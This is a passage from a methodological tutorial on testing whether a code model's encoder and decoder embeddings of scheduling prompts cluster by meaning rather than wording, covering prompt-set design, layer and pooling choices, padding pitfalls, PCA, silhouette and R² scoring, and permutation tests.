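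For constraint programs, milder rewrites make a fairer test. An analyst can rename `start` to `s`, reorder the constraints, or replace `start[2] < start[4]` with `start[4] > start[2]`. The last rewrite, like swapping the job numbers in a prompt, means that the same symbol no longer always goes with the same meaning. Changing only the `<` to `>` gives a nearly identical program with a different meaning.

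### MELD, a crossed set of mathematical statements

Many mathematical facts can be stated in the vocabularies of two different fields. Ye, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Does My Embedding Reflect That A = B?*, collected 270 pairs of equivalent statements in a dataset called MELD, with 30 pairs for each of nine combinations of fields, such as graph theory and linear algebra. Each combination is therefore a small crossed set of 30 meanings, each worded in both vocabularies. A language model wrote the pairs, the researchers revised them by hand to make the wording less similar, and a second language model checked that the statements were valid and equivalent.

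The researchers computed a vector for each of the 540 statements and checked whether its nearest neighbour was its equivalent partner. It was for 25% of statements with the best existing embedding model and 2.8% with the worst. In a two-dimensional plot, the statements about vector spaces and modules cluster by field, and equivalent statements are far apart. The researchers conclude that embedding models tend to group statements by terminology instead of by the underlying mathematics.

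Equivalence does not dominate the vectors, but they do contain information about it. In the best existing model, a statement's equivalent partner was among its ten nearest neighbours 77% of the time, whereas guessing would find the partner about 0.2% of the time. A reader who saw only the plot could easily conclude that the model had missed the equivalence altogether.

MELD's idea of equivalence is also looser than the one a prompt set needs. One pair defines the identity map first as the function that sends each element of a set to itself, and then as an arrow that leaves other arrows unchanged when combined with them. The definitions agree for sets, but the second also covers objects that aren't sets, so a model that represents the two somewhat differently isn't entirely wrong. Prompts for programs allow a stricter standard, because people can run the programs.

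### Size, length, authorship and splits

The number of meanings limits what a crossed set can show more than the number of prompts does. Ten paraphrases of one problem share its peculiarities, so they aren't ten independent observations. If a model passes the triplet test for 70% of meanings, the 95% margin of error is about 20 percentage points with 20 independent meanings and about 9 points with 100.

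A set of generated meanings can easily be less varied than it looks. For example, five jobs give 20 ordered pairs for a precedence rule, and combining these with three objectives gives 60 meanings, but only three if the job numbers are ignored. A team that wants to draw conclusions about scheduling in general should also include other kinds of rule, such as deadlines, machine breakdowns and setup times.

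Within each style, prompts with different meanings should be similar in length. Styles can differ in length, because length is part of wording. In the table, the tardiness prompts are one or two words longer than the makespan prompts in every style, so prompts that seem to cluster by objective could partly be clustering by length. Writing "the overall makespan" in the terse prompts would even out their lengths. The final count should use the model's tokens rather than words. A meaning with no precedence rule would be seven words shorter in the terse style, and adding a redundant sentence such as "Job 2 must run for its duration" would restore the length without changing which programs are correct.

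Language models can easily write paraphrases, and Amarasinghe and colleagues used ChatGPT to restyle the descriptions in their real-world dataset. But each model has a recognisable style. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to tell which of eight models had written a text. It was right 81% of the time on the original texts, compared with 12.5% for guessing. It was still right 56% of the time after a language model had fully paraphrased the texts and the researchers had removed formatting and punctuation.

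If one model writes all the versions of the makespan problem and another writes all the tardiness versions, prompts that seem to cluster by meaning may actually be clustering by author. If one model writes every prompt, the styles may be more alike than they appear. Using the same mix of people and models for every meaning avoids the first problem and reduces the second. Recording who wrote each prompt also lets the analyst colour the plot by author. To keep paraphrases from changing the meaning, Ye and colleagues first had a model split each mathematical statement into assumptions and conclusions. Splitting a prompt into its objective and rules could work the same way.

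Finally, a team that trains anything on the prompts, whether the code model or a probe, should keep all versions of a problem on the same side of the train-test split. Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2018) showed why in *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology*, which examines datasets that pair English questions with database queries. The usual splits put differently worded questions with the same query in both the training and test sets, so a system could succeed by recognising which known query a question called for. When the researchers replaced specific names with slots and kept all questions with the same resulting query on one side of the split, systems that had done very well on the usual splits struggled.

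For the scheduling prompts, this means keeping A and B together with every prompt that differs from them only in its job numbers. Prompt C belongs in this group too, because "job 2 after job 4" means "job 4 before job 2", which differs from A's rule only in which job comes first. Holding out a whole wording style is a separate test of whether what the model or probe has learned carries over to unfamiliar phrasing.

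## Extracting the encoder and decoder vectors

The team runs each prompt through the model, which computes a vector for every token at every layer. The PCA check needs a single vector per prompt, so the team has to decide which layer to take vectors from, which tokens to include, how to combine their vectors and whether to rescale the result. Any of these choices can change the plot, so it is best to make them before seeing any plots.

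### Which layer

In a model like CodeT5, the last encoder layer is the obvious choice for extracting the encoder vectors. Every decoder layer computes its cross-attention keys and values from the encoder's final output, so any information the decoder uses from the prompt must be there. A distinction found only in an earlier encoder layer may be lost before the decoder can use it.

Using the last decoder layer is harder to justify. The model computes next-token probabilities directly from this layer's output, so training shapes that output to predict the next token. *Layer by Layer* (2025) compared every layer of three language models on standard tests of text vectors. In nearly every test, some intermediate layer beat the last one, by an average of 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

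Yin, Gu and Shen (2026), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, looked for the layers of code models that depend least on surface form. They used two decoder-only models, Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (64 layers). In the first test, they replaced the variable names in each function with random strings and kept only the functions that still passed their unit tests. At each layer, they averaged each version's token vectors and measured the cosine similarity of the two averages. The second test compared solutions to the same problem in different programming languages. In both tests, similarity was at or near its highest in layers 8–15 of Llama and layers 31–43 of Qwen.

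High similarity could mean that a layer gives nearly all programs similar vectors, and these two tests can't rule that out because they compare only programs that should match. A linear classifier at each layer provides further evidence. It predicts from one token's vector which kind of syntax element the token belongs to, such as a loop or a function definition. Its accuracy was highest in the earliest layers, fell to a minimum around layer 9 in Llama and layer 36 in Qwen, and then rose again towards the output, where the model has to produce valid syntax.

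Yin and colleagues also used the averaged vectors to identify pairs of programs that do the same thing, which works only if the vectors for other pairs are less similar. The F1 score, which penalises both missed pairs and false alarms, peaked at 0.823 in layer 9 of Llama and about 0.86 in layer 38 of Qwen. When asked directly whether two programs were equivalent, the same models scored 0.684 and 0.768.

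The middle layers are therefore a reasonable starting point for a decoder-only code model. But the inputs in these tests were programs, and a model may process problem descriptions differently. The two ranges are also at different depths, roughly a quarter to a half of the way through Llama and a half to two-thirds of the way through Qwen, so the layer numbers don't apply to other models. Computing the results for every layer takes little extra computation. A team that wants to show only one layer should choose it using some of the meanings and plot the remaining meanings, because the tidiest of 32 plots may look tidy by chance.

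The vectors should also come from the same point inside each layer. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) recorded vectors at six points per layer and found that the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts form clearly separate groups. Mixing them would produce clusters unrelated to the prompts. The usual choice is the running total after both parts have added their output.

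### Flattening, averaging or taking one token

Flattening lays all the token vectors end to end, so a 512 × 1024 array becomes one list of 524,288 numbers. This loses no information, but PCA then compares prompts position by position, because the first 1,024 numbers always belong to the first token, the next 1,024 to the second, and so on. Adding "Please" to the front of prompt A shifts every later token to a different position, so PCA compares "Please" with "Schedule", "schedule" with "5", and so on to the end of the prompt.

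Suppose, for simplicity, that prompt A has 20 tokens, different tokens have perpendicular vectors of length one, context has no effect, and unused slots contain zeros. Each slot where two prompts have different tokens then adds 2 to the squared distance between them. Adding "Please" at the start of prompt A creates 20 mismatched slots and fills one that was empty, so the squared distance is $20\times 2+1=41$. Changing "before" to "after" affects only one slot, so the squared distance is 2. After flattening, prompt A is therefore about 6.4 units from a polite version of itself but only 1.4 units from prompt C, which asks for a different schedule.

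Averaging does away with the slots. For $n$ tokens with vectors $z_1,\dots,z_n$, the prompt's vector is

$$\bar z=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}z_i.$$

In the same example, adding "Please" now moves prompt A by 0.049 units and changing a word to "after" moves it by 0.071, so the polite version is closer to A. Prompt B is still much farther away, at 0.28 units if it has 35 tokens and shares none with A. A real encoder can bring B closer because it gives related words similar vectors and adjusts each vector to its context.

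Averaging token vectors discards word order, except where self-attention has already encoded it in the vectors. "Job 2 must start before job 4" and "Job 4 must start before job 2" contain the same words, so their average input embeddings are identical, and any difference in the encoder's output comes from its layers. The average input embedding is therefore a useful baseline, because if it produces the same plot as the encoder's output, the clusters may reflect only vocabulary.

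The third option is to use the vector of a single token. Ni, Hernández Ábrego and colleagues (2021), in *Sentence-T5*, compared the options on T5, the general-purpose model whose design CodeT5 follows. They measured how well the similarity between two sentences' vectors agreed with human ratings of their similarity in meaning, with 100 as perfect agreement. Without further training, the first encoder token scored 10.37 and the average over the encoder's tokens scored 55.97. They attribute the first token's poor result to T5's training, which never requires that token to summarise the sentence.

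Training can close this gap. In *RankT5* (2022), a T5 encoder trained to rank search results scored 0.4305 with the first token and 0.4308 with the average. But that training computed each ranking score from the pooled vector. A code generator's loss doesn't push the encoder to summarize the input in a single vector, because the decoder can attend to every encoder vector separately. Averaging is therefore the safer default.

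Averaging over a long prompt can obscure the effect of one short rule. *PoolBench* (2026) benchmarks 19 ways to pool token vectors, some of which keep only part of the text. One keeps only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, so it would drop "before" in prompt A and "after" in prompt C. For a crossed prompt set, a better second plot would average over only the sentence that contains the precedence rule.

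Flattening is still usable when all the prompts have the same number of tokens and differ only at the same positions, as A and C do, but it doesn't work for paraphrases.

### Keeping padding out of the average

Software usually processes prompts in batches and adds padding tokens to the shorter ones so that all have the same length. The sample description that Amarasinghe and colleagues print has 58 words. If its array has one row for each of 512 positions, more than 400 rows are padding.

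An attention mask stops the real tokens from drawing on the padding. The encoder still outputs a vector at every padding position, however, and a plain average over the rows includes them. Let $T$ be the number of rows, $n$ the number of real tokens, $\bar z$ their average and $p$ the average padding vector. The result is

$$\frac{n\bar z+(T-n)p}{T}=p+\frac{n}{T}(\bar z-p).$$

If $p$ is much the same for every prompt, longer prompts end up farther from it. Suppose the software pads prompts to 40 tokens, and A has 20 real tokens while B has 36. Suppose also that their true averages both lie about 10 units from $p$ in nearly the same direction, and differ by about 1 unit because of content. With the padding included, A is 5 units from $p$ and B is 9. The difference in length now separates them by 4 units, while the differences in content have shrunk to less than 1, so the first principal component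 mostly measures length. Padding every prompt to 512 tokens gives the same plot, since it shrinks all the distances by the same factor. Padding each batch to its own longest prompt is worse, because a prompt's position then depends on its batch.

Summing only the vectors of real tokens and dividing by $n$ fixes this. *Padding Tone* (2025) found that padding vectors can contain information about the prompt in some image generators whose text encoders had received further training. In CodeT5, though, the mask also hides the padding positions from the decoder, so their vectors cannot affect the program.

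A more serious mistake is to leave out the mask, so that the model processes padding as ordinary text. *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects* (Himelstein, LeVi et al., 2025) tested the effect in ten chat models by placing up to 128 unmasked padding tokens before each prompt. The vectors changed markedly in the two Llama 2 models and two small Qwen models, while the Gemma models were resilient. In a two-dimensional PCA plot for one of the Llama 2 models, the points shifted as the padding increased. According to the paper, this mistake can happen by accident in a widely used software library if the user forgets to pass the mask. A user can check for it by running a short prompt alone and then in a batch with a long one. The vectors of the short prompt's real tokens should be the same both times, apart from rounding error.

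Truncation is also worth checking. If the software cuts prompts at 512 tokens, it removes text from the end, which is where the instruction is in the scheduling data.

### Whether to rescale

Dividing each prompt's vector by its norm keeps only its direction, which prevents a few much longer vectors from dominating the leading components, as they otherwise can. Centring the data and scaling individual coordinates are separate steps that belong to PCA. If an average includes nonzero padding vectors, normalizing it doesn't correct the problem, because the number of real tokens also affects the average's direction.

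In decoder-only models, it is better to remove the vector at the first token position before averaging. Ning and colleagues found that this vector is far longer than the others in the middle layers of both GPT-2 and LLaMA. The first token cannot draw on later ones, so if every prompt starts with the same marker, this vector is identical for all of them. However, its share of the average depends on prompt length. If it is 100 times as long as a typical vector, it adds 5 typical lengths to the average of a 20-token prompt but less than 3 to that of a 35-token prompt. Prompt length could then become the leading component even though the team had excluded all the padding.

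A team can make the plot with and without rescaling. If the clusters appear only without rescaling, they come from differences in vector size, which may have little to do with what the prompts mean.

### Teacher forcing and free generation

The decoder's vectors depend on the program text so far, so they can differ between teacher forcing, where that text comes from the reference program, and free generation, where it comes from the model's own output.

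Teacher forcing is convenient because it needs only one pass through the decoder and matches how the model was trained. But it gives the decoder different text for different problems, so the decoder would produce different vectors for a list of import statements and a list of constraints even if the encoder's vectors were the same for both. Clusters by program type may therefore show only that the programs differ. To test for this, a team can feed in the same reference programs with an empty prompt. Any clusters that remain don't depend on the problem description.

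The scheduling study may have this weakness. Amarasinghe and colleagues write in their revised version that the decoder embeddings show how the model represents the "target" formulations, their usual word for the reference programs. That suggests teacher forcing, although they don't state whether they fed in the reference programs. Teacher forcing is easy to do unintentionally, because common software feeds the reference program to a T5-type decoder whenever the user supplies it to calculate the loss.

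Free generation shows the decoder in states it reaches on its own, but the program text still influences the vectors, and that text now includes the model's mistakes. Two prompts with the same meaning can produce different vectors because the model used the variable name `start` for one and `s` for the other. Random sampling adds more variation, so the model should always output its most likely token.

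### The first decoding step

The simplest way to exclude program text is to take the decoder's vector at the first step, so a decoder plot should start with this vector. At that step the decoder has received only the start token, which is the same for every prompt, so the vector depends only on the prompt. Ni and colleagues point out that the decoder then works like an extra pooling layer, because its cross-attention combines the encoder's vectors into one. This pooling uses learned weights instead of an arbitrary average.

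A PCA plot can miss much of the information in a vector. In the test against human ratings, the first decoder output of the untuned T5 scored only 23.38, well below the encoder average. The gap was much smaller for classifiers trained on the vectors to do tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review, with average accuracies of 81.69% and 88.96%. The first decoder output evidently contains a good deal of information that has little influence on the distances a PCA plot displays.

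A more basic limitation is that the first step only has to prepare the first token. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) points out that in decoder-only models, two texts with different meanings can get similar final vectors if the same words are likely to come next. In the example program from the scheduling study, the sections for the model, the constraints and the objective all start with a comment marked by "#". If "#" is a token of its own, the decoder's first vector doesn't need to encode which of these sections to write, let alone whether job 2 goes first. The decoder can get both from the encoder later. An overlap between prompts A and C at the first step is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't distinguish them. A middle decoder layer may show more, because it is less closely tied to the next token.

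A shared prefix partly solves this problem. The team gives the decoder the same opening for every prompt, for example a program that stops just before the inequality sign in `start[2] < start[4]`, and extracts the vector at that point. Because the program text is identical, any differences between the vectors still come from the prompt, but the decoder must now predict "<" or ">". The vectors for A and B should be close together, with C's farther away. The prefix must suit every prompt in the comparison, so this method works for the two precedence rules but not for problems that need entirely different programs.

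### Decoder-only models

Most code generators today have only a decoder. *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) observes that we can still regard such a model as an encoder and a decoder with shared weights, because it first processes the whole prompt and then generates the output. The states at the prompt tokens serve as the encoder vectors, and the states at the generated tokens serve as the decoder vectors.

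| Purpose | Encoder-decoder model | Decoder-only model |
|---|---|---|
| See how the model represents the prompt | Average of the encoder's output over real tokens | Average of the states at the prompt's tokens, for each layer |
| See what is available before any program text | Decoder vector at the first step | State at the last prompt token |
| Compare prompts at a choice within the program | Decoder vector after a shared prefix | State at the end of the same prefix |

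The prompt states match the encoder less closely than this suggests. An encoder lets every token draw on the whole prompt, so changing "before" to "after" can affect all 20 vectors of prompt A. In a decoder-only model, only the states of the last four tokens ("before", "job", "4" and the full stop) can differ between A and C. If the prompt stated the rule first, nearly every state could reflect it. The rule should therefore come at the same point in prompts with different meanings, or its position will affect the distances.

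The last prompt token's vector can draw on the whole prompt, but the model uses it to predict the first program token, so it has the same limitation as the vector from the first decoding step. It is also biased toward the tokens just before it. *Causal2Vec* (2025) cites evidence that the vector of a closing marker depends heavily on the tokens near the end of the text, and *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) found that last-token vectors got sharply worse at capturing similarity as the input grew longer. Ending every prompt with the same sentence, such as "Write the program", at least prevents differences in the final word from separating the points. Chat prompts usually end with a fixed marker that opens the model's turn, which has a similar effect.

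The states at generated tokens have the same drawbacks as the vectors of a separate decoder. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) analyses these states separately from the prompt's states, and asks the model to solve each problem so that the generated tokens' states reflect the solution process as well as the wording of the question. If the model writes out its reasoning before the program, the state at the first program token also depends on that reasoning. Two prompts might then have similar states at that token because the model restated both in the same words, which doesn't show that their states were similar when the model first read them.

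### Models that still have a separate encoder

Encoder-decoder models have become less common, though there is little evidence that the design is inferior. In *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds at sizes from about 150 million to 8 billion parameters. The decoder-only models used compute more efficiently in pretraining, but after instruction tuning the encoder-decoder models did as well or better on various tasks.

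Google has released two recent families of this type, both converted from decoder-only Gemma models. The first, *T5Gemma*, was announced in 2025 and comes in pretrained and instruction-tuned versions. Its models use ordinary cross-attention in every decoder layer, so the original form of the check applies unchanged.

The second family has three sizes, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues (2025), in *T5Gemma 2*, merged the decoder's self-attention and cross-attention into one operation that divides attention across prompt and program tokens together. The encoder's vectors still depend only on the prompt, and the first decoding step still comes before any program text, so both plots can be interpreted as before. After light instruction tuning, the largest model solved 76.8% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, compared with 70.7%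 for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. But Google released only the pretrained versions, and the largest of these solves 30.5%. A team that wants to check a capable code generator would have to fine-tune the released model first.

DiffusionGemma has an encoder and a decoder but needs a different procedure. According to *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), each token in the encoder can draw only on earlier ones, while the decoder's tokens can all draw on each other, which is the reverse of T5. The encoder's vectors therefore behave like the prompt states of a decoder-only model. Hugging Face's *DiffusionGemma* describes how the decoder starts with a block of random tokens, 256 by default, and repeatedly revises the whole block instead of writing from left to right. If the starting block differs between prompts, the decoder's vectors will differ too. Giving every prompt the same random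 block would remove this source of difference at the first revision.

The original check also applies to the CodeT5 family, which researchers still use for specialised tasks. *Static Program Slicing Using Language Models With Dataflow-Aware Pretraining and Constrained Decoding* (2026), for instance, builds on CodeT5+ to find the parts of a program that affect a given value. It uses an encoder-decoder model partly because the encoder can process the whole program at once.

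## Running PCA and scoring the clusters

Once there is one vector per prompt, PCA takes a few lines of code. It is harder to turn the impression that points "cluster" into a number that can be compared with chance. PCA can't do this alone, because it "does not itself discover semantic groups" (*On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

### The procedure

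1. Stack the vectors of all the prompts as the rows of a matrix and subtract the average row from each. Call the result $\tilde X$.
2. Decide whether to divide each column by its standard deviation.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition $\tilde X=U\Sigma V^{T}$. The columns $v_1,v_2,\dots$ of $V$ are the principal components, and the diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$
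4. Project each row of $\tilde X$ onto $v_1$ and $v_2$ to get the prompt's position on the plot.
5. Report the share of the variance that the plot holds, $(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)/\sum_j\sigma_j^2$.
6. Compute the scores described below in the plane, then with more components, up to all of them.

The decomposition gives the same components as the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, with $\lambda_k=\sigma_k^2/(n-1)$, without building that matrix. For flattened vectors of 524,288 numbers, the covariance matrix would have about 275 billion entries.

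A small prompt set makes a PCA plot look more complete than it is. Subtracting the mean makes the rows add up to zero, so $n$ prompts give at most $n-1$ components with any variance. The 900 scheduling prompts give at most 899, whether each vector has 1,024 numbers or half a million. Twelve prompts give at most 11, so the two largest must hold at least 18% of the variance even if the vectors are pure noise.

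Ning and colleagues don't centre the vectors because they want to preserve the position of the origin. That makes sense for their pictures of how vectors move through a model's layers, but it is a bad choice for comparing prompts, because the vectors of code models mostly point the same way. In *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026) divided the length of the average vector by the average length of the vectors. In Qwen2.5-Coder the ratio was between 0.92 and 0.97, depending on the layer. If the vectors are about equally long, the part they all share makes up 85% to 94% of their total squared length. Without centring, the first component would mostly point along this shared part, and a team could report "90% explained" for an axis that barely distinguishes one prompt from another.

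Dividing each column by its standard deviation gives every coordinate equal influence. This is necessary when the columns have different units, such as seconds and kilograms. A model's coordinates have no such units, so the usual choice is not to scale them. If a few coordinates account for most of the variance, a second plot with scaling will show whether they produced the pattern.

All the prompts in a comparison should go into one PCA fit. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, repeatedly fed a model its own output and used text embeddings to track how the text changed. The study fitted PCA to all conditions together, rather than to each run separately, so that the coordinates would be comparable. Another option is to fit the axes to a reference set and project everything else onto them, as *Autonomous phase discovery* (2026) does. These axes capture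 only the directions in which the reference set varies, so if fine-tuning creates a new distinction between prompts, axes fitted to the original model's embeddings may miss it.

Encoder and decoder vectors need separate PCA fits because a coordinate in one doesn't correspond to the same-numbered coordinate in the other. Two checkpoints of one model can share a fit, but the first component may then only separate the checkpoints. Subtracting each checkpoint's mean from its vectors before fitting removes the offset between the two checkpoints.

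### How much two components leave out

In Kaplanski's data, two components typically explained 10% to 15% of the variance for short outputs and about 25% for longer text. He therefore used two components for plots and ten for clustering.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a conclusion based on a plot of this kind. In an earlier paper, 25 language models each responded 50 times to a request for a metaphor involving time. The paper reported two main clusters in a PCA plot of the answers, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver", but didn't give the explained variance. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15 newer models and 12 topics. The first two components explained only 25% to 41% of the variance, and reaching 90% took 60 to 110 components. Three clustering methods applied to the full vectors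 all found more than two clusters for every topic.

A language model also labeled the time metaphors from the text alone. Of 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river, 18.4% to a sculptor and 13.6% to a weaver, and some made more than one comparison. So the answers were repetitive, but they had one dominant metaphor and many rarer ones, which isn't what the two clusters suggested.

Even when more than two components are kept, the result can depend on how many. Diera and colleagues looked for the programming language that works best as a go-between when matching solutions to the same problem. They shortened the vectors with PCA, trying eight lengths from 16 to 256 components, then mapped the vectors for two languages into the space of a third and checked whether the solutions still matched. For matching code with code, Ruby was the best go-between with 96 components or fewer, and PHP was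 the best with 106 or more. For matching English descriptions with code, Ruby came first and Python second at every length. The researchers therefore treat the result for English descriptions as firm, but conclude from the code-with-code result only that several languages do about equally well.

A prompt check can follow the same routine, scoring the clusters at 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 components and in the full space. If the prompts seem to cluster by meaning at 10 components but not at 5 or 20, the finding is too fragile to report as more than a hint.

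### The silhouette score and R²

The silhouette score measures how much closer a prompt is to others with the same label than to those with a different one. For prompt $i$, let $a_i$ be its average distance to the other prompts with its label. Let $b_i$ be its average distance to the prompts with the nearest other label. Then

$$s_i=\frac{b_i-a_i}{\max(a_i,b_i)},$$

and the score for the whole set is the average of the $s_i$. It runs from −1 to 1. A score near zero means that prompts are about as close to another group as to their own.

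The same points can be scored under two labellings. *LASA* (2026) does this at each layer of a model, grouping texts first by language and then by meaning. A crossed prompt set allows the same comparison with wording in place of language.

The second score, $R^2$, is the share of the total variance that a label explains:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_g\sum_{i\in g}\lVert x_i-\bar x_g\rVert^2}{\sum_i\lVert x_i-\bar x\rVert^2},$$

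where $\bar x_g$ is the average vector of the prompts with label $g$ and $\bar x$ is the average of them all. If all the prompts with the same label have identical vectors, $R^2$ is 1. If every label has the same average, it is 0. In a crossed set with equally many prompts in every combination, the shares for meaning and wording can be added together, and what is left belongs to their interaction and to noise.

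To see how the two scores behave, suppose wording places a prompt at +3 or −3 on one axis and meaning places it at +1 or −1 on another. Every combination occurs equally often, so the prompts sit at the four corners of a rectangle, with many at each corner. The variances along the axes are 9 and 1, so the first principal component is the wording axis, which accounts for 90% of the variance.

For a prompt at (3, 1), half of the prompts with the same wording are at the same corner and half are 2 units away, so $a=1$. The prompts with the other wording are 6 or $\sqrt{40}\approx 6.32$ units away, so $b=6.16$. The silhouette for wording is $(6.16-1)/6.16\approx 0.84$. If we group the points by meaning instead, half of the prompts with the same meaning are at the same corner and half are 6 units away, so $a=3$. Those with the other meaning are 2 or 6.32 units away, so $b=4.16$ and the silhouette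 is $(4.16-3)/4.16\approx 0.28$. By symmetry, every prompt gets the same values. $R^2$ is 90% for wording and 10% for meaning.

Both scores correctly show that the prompts cluster more strongly by wording than by meaning. But the sign of the second coordinate identifies the meaning of every prompt, so a silhouette score of 0.28 can occur even when the meanings are perfectly separated.

The silhouette score is biased against meaning in a crossed set with only one prompt per combination of meaning and wording, like the twelve-prompt table. Every other prompt with the same meaning has a different wording, while each rival meaning includes one prompt with the same wording. With a single prompt at each corner of the rectangle, the silhouette for meaning drops from 0.28 to −0.31, although the vectors haven't changed. Computing $a$ and $b$ only from prompts in other wording styles corrects this.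 In the example, this gives $a=6$, $b=6.32$ and a score of 0.05, which is small but positive.

The score also tends to fall as meanings are added, because $b$ uses the nearest other group and near neighbours become more common. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) avoids a related bias by scoring two groups at a time. Averaging over pairs of meanings also lets us report hard pairs, such as "before" and "after", separately from easy ones.

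### Why the plane and the full space can disagree

The rectangle has only two dimensions, so its plot shows all of the variance, but real vectors vary in many other directions. If we add noise to the example with a total variance of 90, spread thinly over hundreds of directions at right angles to the first two, the plot looks the same but shows only 10% of the variance, the bottom of Kaplanski's range. The silhouettes are still 0.84 and 0.28 in the plane, but they fall to about 0.09 and 0.01 in the full space, because the noise moves every pair of prompts so far apart that differences in wording and meaning hardly affect the distances.

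Meaning can also be missing from the plane altogether. Let four independent factors determine the vectors, each along its own axis and each with two equally common values:

- wording style, at ±3, with a variance of 9
- prompt length, at ±2, with a variance of 4
- the author of the prompt, at ±√3, with a variance of 3
- meaning, at ±1, with a variance of 1

The total variance is 17. The first two components are style and length, and a plot of them captures 13/17, or 76%, of the variance. Meaning accounts for 1/17, or 5.9%, and lies entirely along the fourth component. Prompts with opposite meanings fall on exactly the same points in the plot, although the fourth coordinate is enough to classify every prompt correctly.

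| Example | Variance in the plot | Silhouette for wording: plane | Full space | Silhouette for meaning: plane | Full space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two factors | 100% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Two factors and noise | 10% | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Four factors | 76% | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

The clusters should therefore be scored in both the full space and the PCA plane. *The Curious Case of Visual Grounding* (2025) does this for speech models, scoring groups of similar-sounding words and groups of related words in the full vectors and in two reduced versions. If a grouping scores high in the plane but low in the full space, the plot has isolated a real but small part of the variation. If groupings by meaning score higher in the full space, as in the last row, meaning lies along a component that the plot leaves out.

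Scoring each component separately will find the one that tracks meaning. *LoopICL* (2026) takes the first ten components of a model's vectors and computes how much of the variance along each comes from the class label, the sample's identity and other factors. In the four-factor example, meaning would explain 0% of the variance along the first three components and 100% along the fourth. Multiplying each percentage by that component's share of the total variance and adding the results gives the overall $R^2$ of 5.9%.

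Real networks can behave like this. *From Local Learning to Global Prediction Through Layered Surprise Cascades* (2026) used small classifiers to predict the class labels from three neighbouring components at a time. The classifiers did well on components 4 to 6, so the researchers plotted those. Ning and colleagues instead plot all 15 pairs of the first six components. With so many plots, one may look tidy by chance, so a team that shows only the tidiest should apply the test below to the best of all 15.

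### Testing against chance

$R^2$ is above zero even for random labels, with $k$ groups among $n$ prompts explaining $(k-1)/(n-1)$ of the variance on average. For 60 meanings, each written in three wording styles, that is 59/179, or 33%. If meaning explains a third of the variance in such a set, the result might be due to chance alone.

A permutation test shows how large a score chance would produce. It repeatedly shuffles the labels and recomputes the score. In a crossed set, the shuffling should respect the design:

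1. Leave every vector and every wording label as it is.
2. Within each wording style, shuffle the meaning labels among the prompts.
3. Recompute $R^2$ for meaning.
4. Repeat this $N$ times, for example 9,999 times, and count the number $c$ of shuffles whose $R^2$ is at least as high as the real one. The p-value is $(c+1)/(N+1)$.

Shuffling across styles would let differences in wording affect the chance scores. With five prompts at each corner of the rectangle, 20 in all, and a real $R^2$ for meaning of 10%, about 18% of unrestricted shuffles score at least as high because they happen to put more of one wording in one group. The effect of meaning would therefore not be significant, even though meaning separates the prompts perfectly. Of the 63,504 possible shuffles within styles, only the true labelling and the one that swaps the two meanings throughout match the real score.

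When each meaning appears once in each of $W$ styles, the average chance score is $(1-R^2_{\text{wording}})/W$. Printing it next to the real score helps readers judge the size of the effect, which a p-value alone doesn't show.

A label that covers only part of the meaning, such as the objective, needs a different shuffle. All versions of a problem share an objective, so the test should reassign objectives to whole problems and keep the versions together. The twelve-prompt table is too small for this test because its four meanings can be split into two pairs in only three ways, which means the p-value can't go below 1/3.

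Groups found by a clustering algorithm need their own chance baseline, because the algorithm will also divide random points into groups. *Examining the Limits of Word2Vec with Toki Pona* (2026) ran its clustering 30 times on random vectors for this reason. Thirty runs are enough for a rough comparison, but they can't give a p-value below about 0.03.

### Baselines that a good score has to beat

Passing the permutation test shows that the model's vectors for prompts with the same meaning have something in common. That might only be shared vocabulary. The simplest way to check is to replace each vector with the prompt's word counts and repeat the analysis.

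The twelve prompts in the table show how well this crude method can do. If we ignore capitals and punctuation, wording style explains 87% of the variance in their word counts. The averages of three styles always lie in a plane, so a two-dimensional PCA plot of the counts captures at least 87% of the variance, and it shows the prompts grouped by style. Meaning explains 5.7%, compared with a chance average of 4.4%. The difference is small, but only 16 of the 576 distinct shuffles of the meaning labels reach 5.7%, which gives a p-value of 0.03.

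A method that only counts words passes the test for meaning because "total", "weighted", "tardiness" and "of" each help to mark the tardiness objective in two of the three styles. The precedence rule doesn't help it pass, since "before", "earlier" and "precedes" each occur in only one style. An encoder that gives these three words a common effect on its vectors does something word counts can't, so scores for the precedence rule are more informative than scores for the objective.

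Diera and colleagues used a similar baseline for programming languages. Of the 11 languages they compared, Java shares the most words with English problem descriptions, but its vectors were among the farthest from English, so shared vocabulary doesn't explain which languages came closest. Length was a bigger problem. Before they restricted the programs to similar lengths, the correlation between a language's similarity to English and its average program length reached 0.96 in one layer of Qwen2.5-Coder. For prompts, one line of code can compute the correlation between each component and the number of tokens.

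Another baseline is the model before fine-tuning, run with the same prompts, layer and pooling. Any grouping already present in this model did not come from fine-tuning. The two models can be compared by their scores in the full embedding space, which don't require shared PCA axes.

The team should also run a checkpoint that fails at the task. Amarasinghe and colleagues had several, including some that solved none of the test problems. If a failed checkpoint produces the same clusters as one that solves everything, the clusters can't explain the success. A checkpoint whose programs run but return wrong schedules makes a better comparison than one whose programs crash.

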